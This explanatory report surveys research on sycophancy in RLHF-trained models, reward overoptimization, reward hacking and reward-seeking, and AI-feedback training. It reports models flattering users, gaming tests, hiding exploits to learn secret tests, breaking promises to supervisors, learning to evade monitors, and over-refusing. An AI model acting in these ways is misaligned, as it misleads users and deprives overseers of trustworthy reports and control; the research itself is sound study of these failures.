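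In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic requests. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

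To see whether raters rewarded sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using 23 features. They then estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

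A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. A model wrote persuasive answers that agreed with each one, and the researchers kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates how much it favors false answers, because the bare correction explained nothing. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

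Human raters, too, usually preferred the explained correction but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's conversation, so their errors probably didn't come from wanting to hear agreement, though some may have shared the misconception. They also had no internet access, so they had to judge each answer by how convincing it sounded.

### When optimization increases agreement

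Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. For the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, the change in the share of agreeing answers is exactly

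change = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

The covariance and the average (E) are taken over the reference model's answers. Agreement therefore rises when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.

If the reference model agrees with probability p, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀]

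where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ the average over correcting ones. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the user, so a model that is sure of its facts changes little unless the rewards differ greatly.

Under weak optimization, when β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately

p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

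so its direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward.

The raters' bias enters through mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues define B as the average, over mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, B equals the difference in average reward between the agreeing and correcting answers, so a positive B means that weak optimization will increase agreement.

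One of the paper's prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user guesses that it can. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Suppose also that 90% of its corrections are curt and have a reward of 0, while the other 10% explain the facts well and have a reward of 3. Raters then prefer agreement to a curt correction 73% of the time (log-odds of 1), but to a good explanation only 12% of the time (log-odds of −2). The average log-odds is B = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−2) = 0.7, which equals the average reward for agreement (1) minus the average reward for corrections (0.3).

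| β | m₁ (agreeing) | m₀ (correcting) | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | 50% |
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 53% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 41.24 | 15% |

Agreement rises at first, as B predicts, but stronger optimization moves most of the probability to the few excellent explanations, so agreement falls. The opposite would happen if a few agreeing answers had the highest scores. Average rewards therefore reliably predict how agreement will change only when optimization is weak.

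Counting how often agreement wins can also mislead. If 35% of the corrections were good explanations, raters would still choose the agreeing answer in 52% of mixed comparisons. But B would be −0.05, because agreement's losses by wide margins would outweigh its more frequent wins by modest ones. Weak optimization would then reduce agreement.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough B still guarantees a reward gap in favor of agreement. If the real and fitted preference probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the model's average error on them is two percentage points, the guarantee requires B to exceed 0.22.

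Best-of-n similarly changes agreement, A, by n · Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹), where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given one. As n grows, the change comes to depend only on answers near the top of the ranking.

The theory doesn't explain why raters would favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing answer may feel kinder, or that the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

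### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions from Sharma's tests, in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

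On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then applied best-of-n to a different model's answers. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic where the reward model had favored agreement, and less likely where it had favored correction. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised version it started from.

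This supports the predicted direction of change, but the measured tilt may not be entirely due to agreement. The two sets of instructions could also have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. A reward model that scores encouraging answers higher would appear to favor agreement. The reward models were also small by commercial standards, and the theorems assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. Even if the figures are taken at face value, correction received the higher average reward on most prompts.

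### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that would stop agreement from rising. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

In the muscle example at β = 2, the penalty is 2 · ln(1.65/1.35) ≈ 0.40, which lowers agreement from 55% back to 50%. At β = 1, no penalty is needed. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, so it keeps as much as possible of what the model otherwise learns from the reward. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference model already had.

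A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. They did not train a model with either penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

The penalty requires software that detects when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Users often only imply what they believe, and an answer can endorse a claim through what it emphasizes. If the detector mistakes neutral answers for agreement, training will discourage neutrality. If it misses subtle endorsements, training will favor those over open agreement. If it treats true claims as false, the model will learn to contradict users who are right.

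### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though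 OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Adding a second reward signal can change which answer scores higher, even if the original signal stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while users' ratings put the agreeing answer 2 points ahead. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, the agreeing answer scores higher when user ratings have more than a third of the weight. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or say how much each change contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

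OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in A/B tests, which compare their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the model because of the positive user data, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Like the new reward signal, the A/B tests measured whether users liked the answers, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased users too much.

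By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good.

### Why users reward agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how agreeable answers affect the people who receive them. They first asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, to react to things users had done or planned to do. The models affirmed the users' actions 49% more often than people did.

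This average covers three kinds of request. On general advice questions, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of actions involving deception, forgery and the like. The paper plots the first two results as differences from the human rate, so "49% more often" appears to mean percentage points. The rates exclude answers that did not clearly affirm or reject the action.

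Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared agreeable AI replies with more critical ones. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
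|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who received agreeable replies with those who received critical ones, so part of the gap may come from critical replies lowering people's confidence. The experiments also measured intentions and did not check whether participants later apologized. Neither a warmer tone nor labeling the reply as AI-generated significantly changed these results.

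Participants nevertheless trusted the agreeable versions more and were more willing to use them again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality in both the live chat and the first imagined-conflict experiment. That version also reports that the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective.

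A participant may rate such a reply highly because they value support, mistake agreement for good judgment, or can't see how the other person experienced the conflict. The rating doesn't show which reason applies, and a developer who trains on it will reinforce the agreeable reply regardless.

### Does RLHF cause sycophancy?

The evidence on sycophancy in models before RLHF is mixed. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that both larger size and instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models more sycophantic. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy in another 2023 test, which Yao and colleagues cite.

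Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviors. They tested 13 versions of open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt. They gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong, and later training mostly preserved such rankings of sources. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's claim, so some of the effect was not deference.

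The tendency to give in to objections mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept their correct answers. The finished assistants gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones.

RLHF was not necessary for sycophancy to appear. In the Tülu 3 models, sycophancy was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage of training.

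Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can be misleading. Suppose a base model favors the right answer over a wrong one by 1 in log-odds, and a user's suggestion shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the wrong one, so the model changes its answer. A finished model that starts with a lead of 4 keeps its answer even if the suggestion shifts the log-odds by 3, twice as much. The finished model looks more resistant only because it was more certain, and the same certainty in a wrong answer would make it resist a user's correction. These tests record only which letter the model chooses, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

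Reward signals can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-n sampling, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often and gave more biased praise, though it was already sycophantic when that stage began. The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored.

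The raters' preference for agreement also varies between data sets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable answers were and whether the user's claims were valid. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
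|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement occurs when the user is right, so it is often justified. As with jargon, though, a reward model could learn to reward agreement itself, even when the user is wrong. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, has the worst result for invalid moral claims. That fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions, but the data sets also differ in models, topics and instructions.

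Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with rules that emphasized 20 such values agreed with users when it shouldn't have 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the rules emphasized the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

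Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning set a starting level of sycophancy, and preference training raises or lowers it depending on which responses it rewards. These results therefore don't support the simple claim that RLHF causes sycophancy.

### Measurements in late 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models, the newest of which were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 prompts designed to invite unwarranted agreement. When the models had no information about the user, they gave in on 0.18% to 47.88% of prompts, depending on the model. Developers can therefore keep the rate low, at least on a test like this one.

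Many assistants now store information about their users. Placing a one-paragraph user profile directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points for the much older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The user's profile added only 3.9 points when a long conversation about science and math separated it from the question.

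The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for those who seemed most open to it. The users were synthetic, so these figures show how sensitive the models are to such cues rather than how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations.

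## What happens when the reward is pursued too hard

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal is to finish the course quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used that score as the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

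DeepMind (2020) treats this as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. The extra rewards changed which behavior earned the most reward. The score is probably a fair measure of progress for a poor player who mostly drives forward, but it stopped being one when the agent got good at raising it.

### Why a proxy can fail

The boat is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A proxy reward would be completely safe only if raising it could never lower the true reward. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* shows how demanding that is. If a policy can mix its actions in any proportions, the proxy must rank every possible policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. It isn't enough to rank the individual answers correctly:

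| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Half A, half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

C scores highest and A lowest under both rewards. But a policy that switches from the mixture to always giving B raises its proxy reward from 1.5 to 2 and lowers its true reward from 1.5 to 1.

With enough optimization, this policy would end up at C, which is best by both measures. So the theorem shows only that nearly every proxy can mislead. Experiments are needed to find out how much harm a proxy does.

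### The founding measurement

Finding the point where real quality starts to fall requires measuring it throughout training, which is expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

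The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − γ log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and γ describes how quickly further optimization reduces it. The paper calls the second coefficient β, but this report uses γ because β stands for the weight on the KL penalty in earlier sections.

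The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, that is at d = α/(2γ), where the gold score is α²/(4γ). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/γ − 1), where the gold score is γd. The table uses made-up values: α = 1 and γ = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.7 and γ = 0.25 for reinforcement learning. A score of 0 is the starting model's average.

| KL divergence | d | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
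|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.18 |
| 16 | 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 36.6 | 6.05 | – | – | 1.51 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | – | 1.24 |

In this example, reinforcement learning would lose all of its gain at a KL divergence of about 270. Best-of-n is unlikely to get far past its peak, because the number of answers it needs grows so fast.

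Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, increasing the proxy's size left α about the same but reduced γ. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

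Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer with a proxy score 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as the answers move away from those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

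Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons along the way should help more. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts that the gold score will be higher by γ · d · log k. At the reinforcement learning peak in the table, two rounds would raise the score from 1.51 to 2.56. This assumes that α and γ stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test.

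The experiment also leaves out human error, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more answers after RLHF even though accuracy had barely improved. A gold score from real raters could therefore keep rising after the answers had stopped getting better.

### DPO and the amount of data

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. That curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fit about as well. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

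Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should let the policy move, given the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the average gain is at most roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

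where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.4σ, and ten times as many allow 4.0σ. The matching limits on KL divergence are 5.7 and 8.0. Moving further than that gains nothing, because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and it risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew in line with √(log M), which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. Plain log M fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. The researchers used simulated preferences and reweighted a fixed set of answers, so they have not yet tested the law with human raters or a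 full training run.

### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose a policy almost always copies the reference model but occasionally gives an answer that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. Its average reward can rise a lot while its KL divergence from the reference model stays tiny. In each row of the table, the mistaken answers raise the average reward by at least about 10. The reference model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

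| Reward of the mistaken answers | How often the policy gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Over 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| Over 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy in the last row gets its extra reward with almost no penalty. It gives the same answers as the reference model 999,999 times in a million, so it is no more useful. The penalty stays large with a light tail, however rare the high-reward answers are.

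Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, weakening the penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. But they think real errors are probably not independent, and the falling gold scores support this view.

The scores from two public reward models mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search algorithm also found high-scoring text for one of the models, but a policy that produced the best of that text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. So this failure doesn't seem to affect these two models, but they are small and old, and future rewards may behave differently. A developer can rule out the failure by putting an upper limit on the reward.

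### Graders that people program

A reward of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing has such a limit built in. Models exploit this kind of reward differently, by passing the test without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the CoastRunners boat is an early example.

A model can't flatter a programmed grader, but people write the grader's tests, and a test covers only what its author thought of. A missing test is a blind spot, like a rater's. A rater watching the boat circle would have noticed the problem at once, and OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. But a program that runs code can catch an error that a rater would miss in a polished answer.

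*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the safety reports released with recent frontier models show reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in that model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

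### Seeking the grader's approval

A larger worry is that a model might learn to pursue the grader's approval in general, which Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call reward-seeking. A model that edits test files or flatters raters has learned a specific behavior that earns reward, whereas a reward-seeking model works out what the current grader rewards and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like a model whose goal is to help.

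Varied training could favor the strategy of working out what the grader wants. Suppose each new kind of task doubles the odds that a model uses whatever strategy earned the reward. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets one doubling. Working out what the grader wants helps on every kind, so after 20 kinds of task its odds have grown about a millionfold. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it starts out very rare. For real training, this is still a hypothesis.

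Højmark and colleagues also cite a November 2025 study from Anthropic, which found that rewarding a model for unintended behavior can make it misbehave in other situations.

In their own study, they tried to measure reward-seeking directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader ahead of the users. Other versions of the study replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law.

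The documents had to describe both sides, because when they mentioned only one side's taste, models tended to attribute that taste to everyone else too.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences grew as reinforcement learning went on. The results changed much less when the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

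A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting honesty and the other wanting the task done. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
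|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning from them that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on which behavior it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

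Training a model to hack rewards had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of two open models that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit test files.

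Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents many times before their method worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret. They checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but on three of four tests it failed to show that the third model put users ahead of the grader. The evidence of growth over training comes from a single run, and the finished o3 might behave differently after safety training.

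### Measuring what training selects for

These experiments show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but they don't show which part of the training is responsible. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning and how much each training pressure contributes. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups.

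The covariance formula for sycophancy answers this question only for one trait and an ideal policy. A developer who could answer it for an actual training run would know which cause to remove. For example, if deception were spreading because one set of tasks rewarded it, fixing those tasks would be better than punishing deception wherever somebody noticed it.

### Will better graders be enough?

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper that began modern RLHF, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he spoke as a private citizen and put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thinks the risk is significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions that slow them down.

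Much of this depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if there is no slowdown. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. These are personal estimates, and none of the experiments in this section produces such probabilities.

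The case for better graders is that developers are good at reducing failures they can measure. In the 2026 tests of unwarranted agreement, the best released model almost never gave in. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced these failures, also worked on larger models, and beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

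*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a better grader solving the problem. Rosu and Wang trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. Their first two rewards scored each investigation separately, and the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included some models with no bad behavior to find. This worked much better. A small model trained this way scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

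Developers can also reward good behavior directly. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic situations, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved models on many other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

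All this progress depends on having a test that can distinguish good behavior from bad. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks exist for them. They contrast these failures with tasks that people can't reliably judge, where a model's errors could pass unnoticed.

A fall in visible misbehavior can also mean models have become better at hiding it. According to Hu and colleagues, penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The method also prevented hacks the monitor had missed, but they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

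Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that some of the relevant reasoning is already hidden. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

Better scores on ordinary tests over the next few model generations won't settle the disagreement, because Christiano expects them too. Repeating the experiment with invented documents on finished models, before and after developers improve their graders, would be more informative. If better graders are enough, the grader's influence on behavior should shrink along with the visible misbehavior. If misbehavior falls while that influence stays strong, the models have mainly learned what the new graders reward. Researchers could also compare how often models cheat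 on checks used in training and on checks kept out of it. Both tests may become harder to run, since more capable models may recognize that the documents are invented.

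## Replacing or assisting the human judge

Raters are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong in ways that more ratings can't fix. They still do much the same job when developers change the pretraining text, penalize agreement or build reward models that represent disagreement. Other methods replace the rater with a language model or a program, or help the rater judge better.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic replaced human raters' judgments of harm with a language model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it tended to go along with harmful requests. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles and used it in two stages.

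In the first stage, the assistant corrected its own answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then gave it a written instruction to point out anything harmful or illegal in that answer, and it replied that hacking was an invasion of privacy. When they instructed it to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The assistant went through four rounds of criticism and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, with a principle drawn at random for each round. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

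In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another language model judged them. The judge received both answers and one principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Its probabilities for the two answers became the label. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and used it for reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

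The labels kept the judge's uncertainty. If the judge gave one answer a 70% probability, the label was 70%, as if that share of raters had chosen it. Rounding such labels up to 100% gave much worse results. A judge that reasoned step by step was nearly certain of every choice, so the researchers forced its probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. This limited the difference between the two answers' scores to about 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

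Raters found the finished model significantly more harmless than one trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm, and the finished model almost never dodged a question. But the instructions for this comparison favored the new model. Anthropic had collected the older human data by asking raters only which answer was more harmless, and they often preferred a refusal to engage. In the final test, it told raters to prefer answers that engaged and explained their objections. The older method might have done better if its raters had received the same instruction.

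AI feedback can also be overoptimized. After too much training, the model became harsh or told people who had sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

People still made many of the judgments. Raters supplied all the helpfulness comparisons and the final evaluation, and the researchers chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way. No principle defines a wise or polite person, so the AI judge had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

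### Specifications, and the models that apply them

Developers now train models on much longer texts. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules and reasons about how they apply. A judge model that also has the rules filters these answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that scores answers against the rules.

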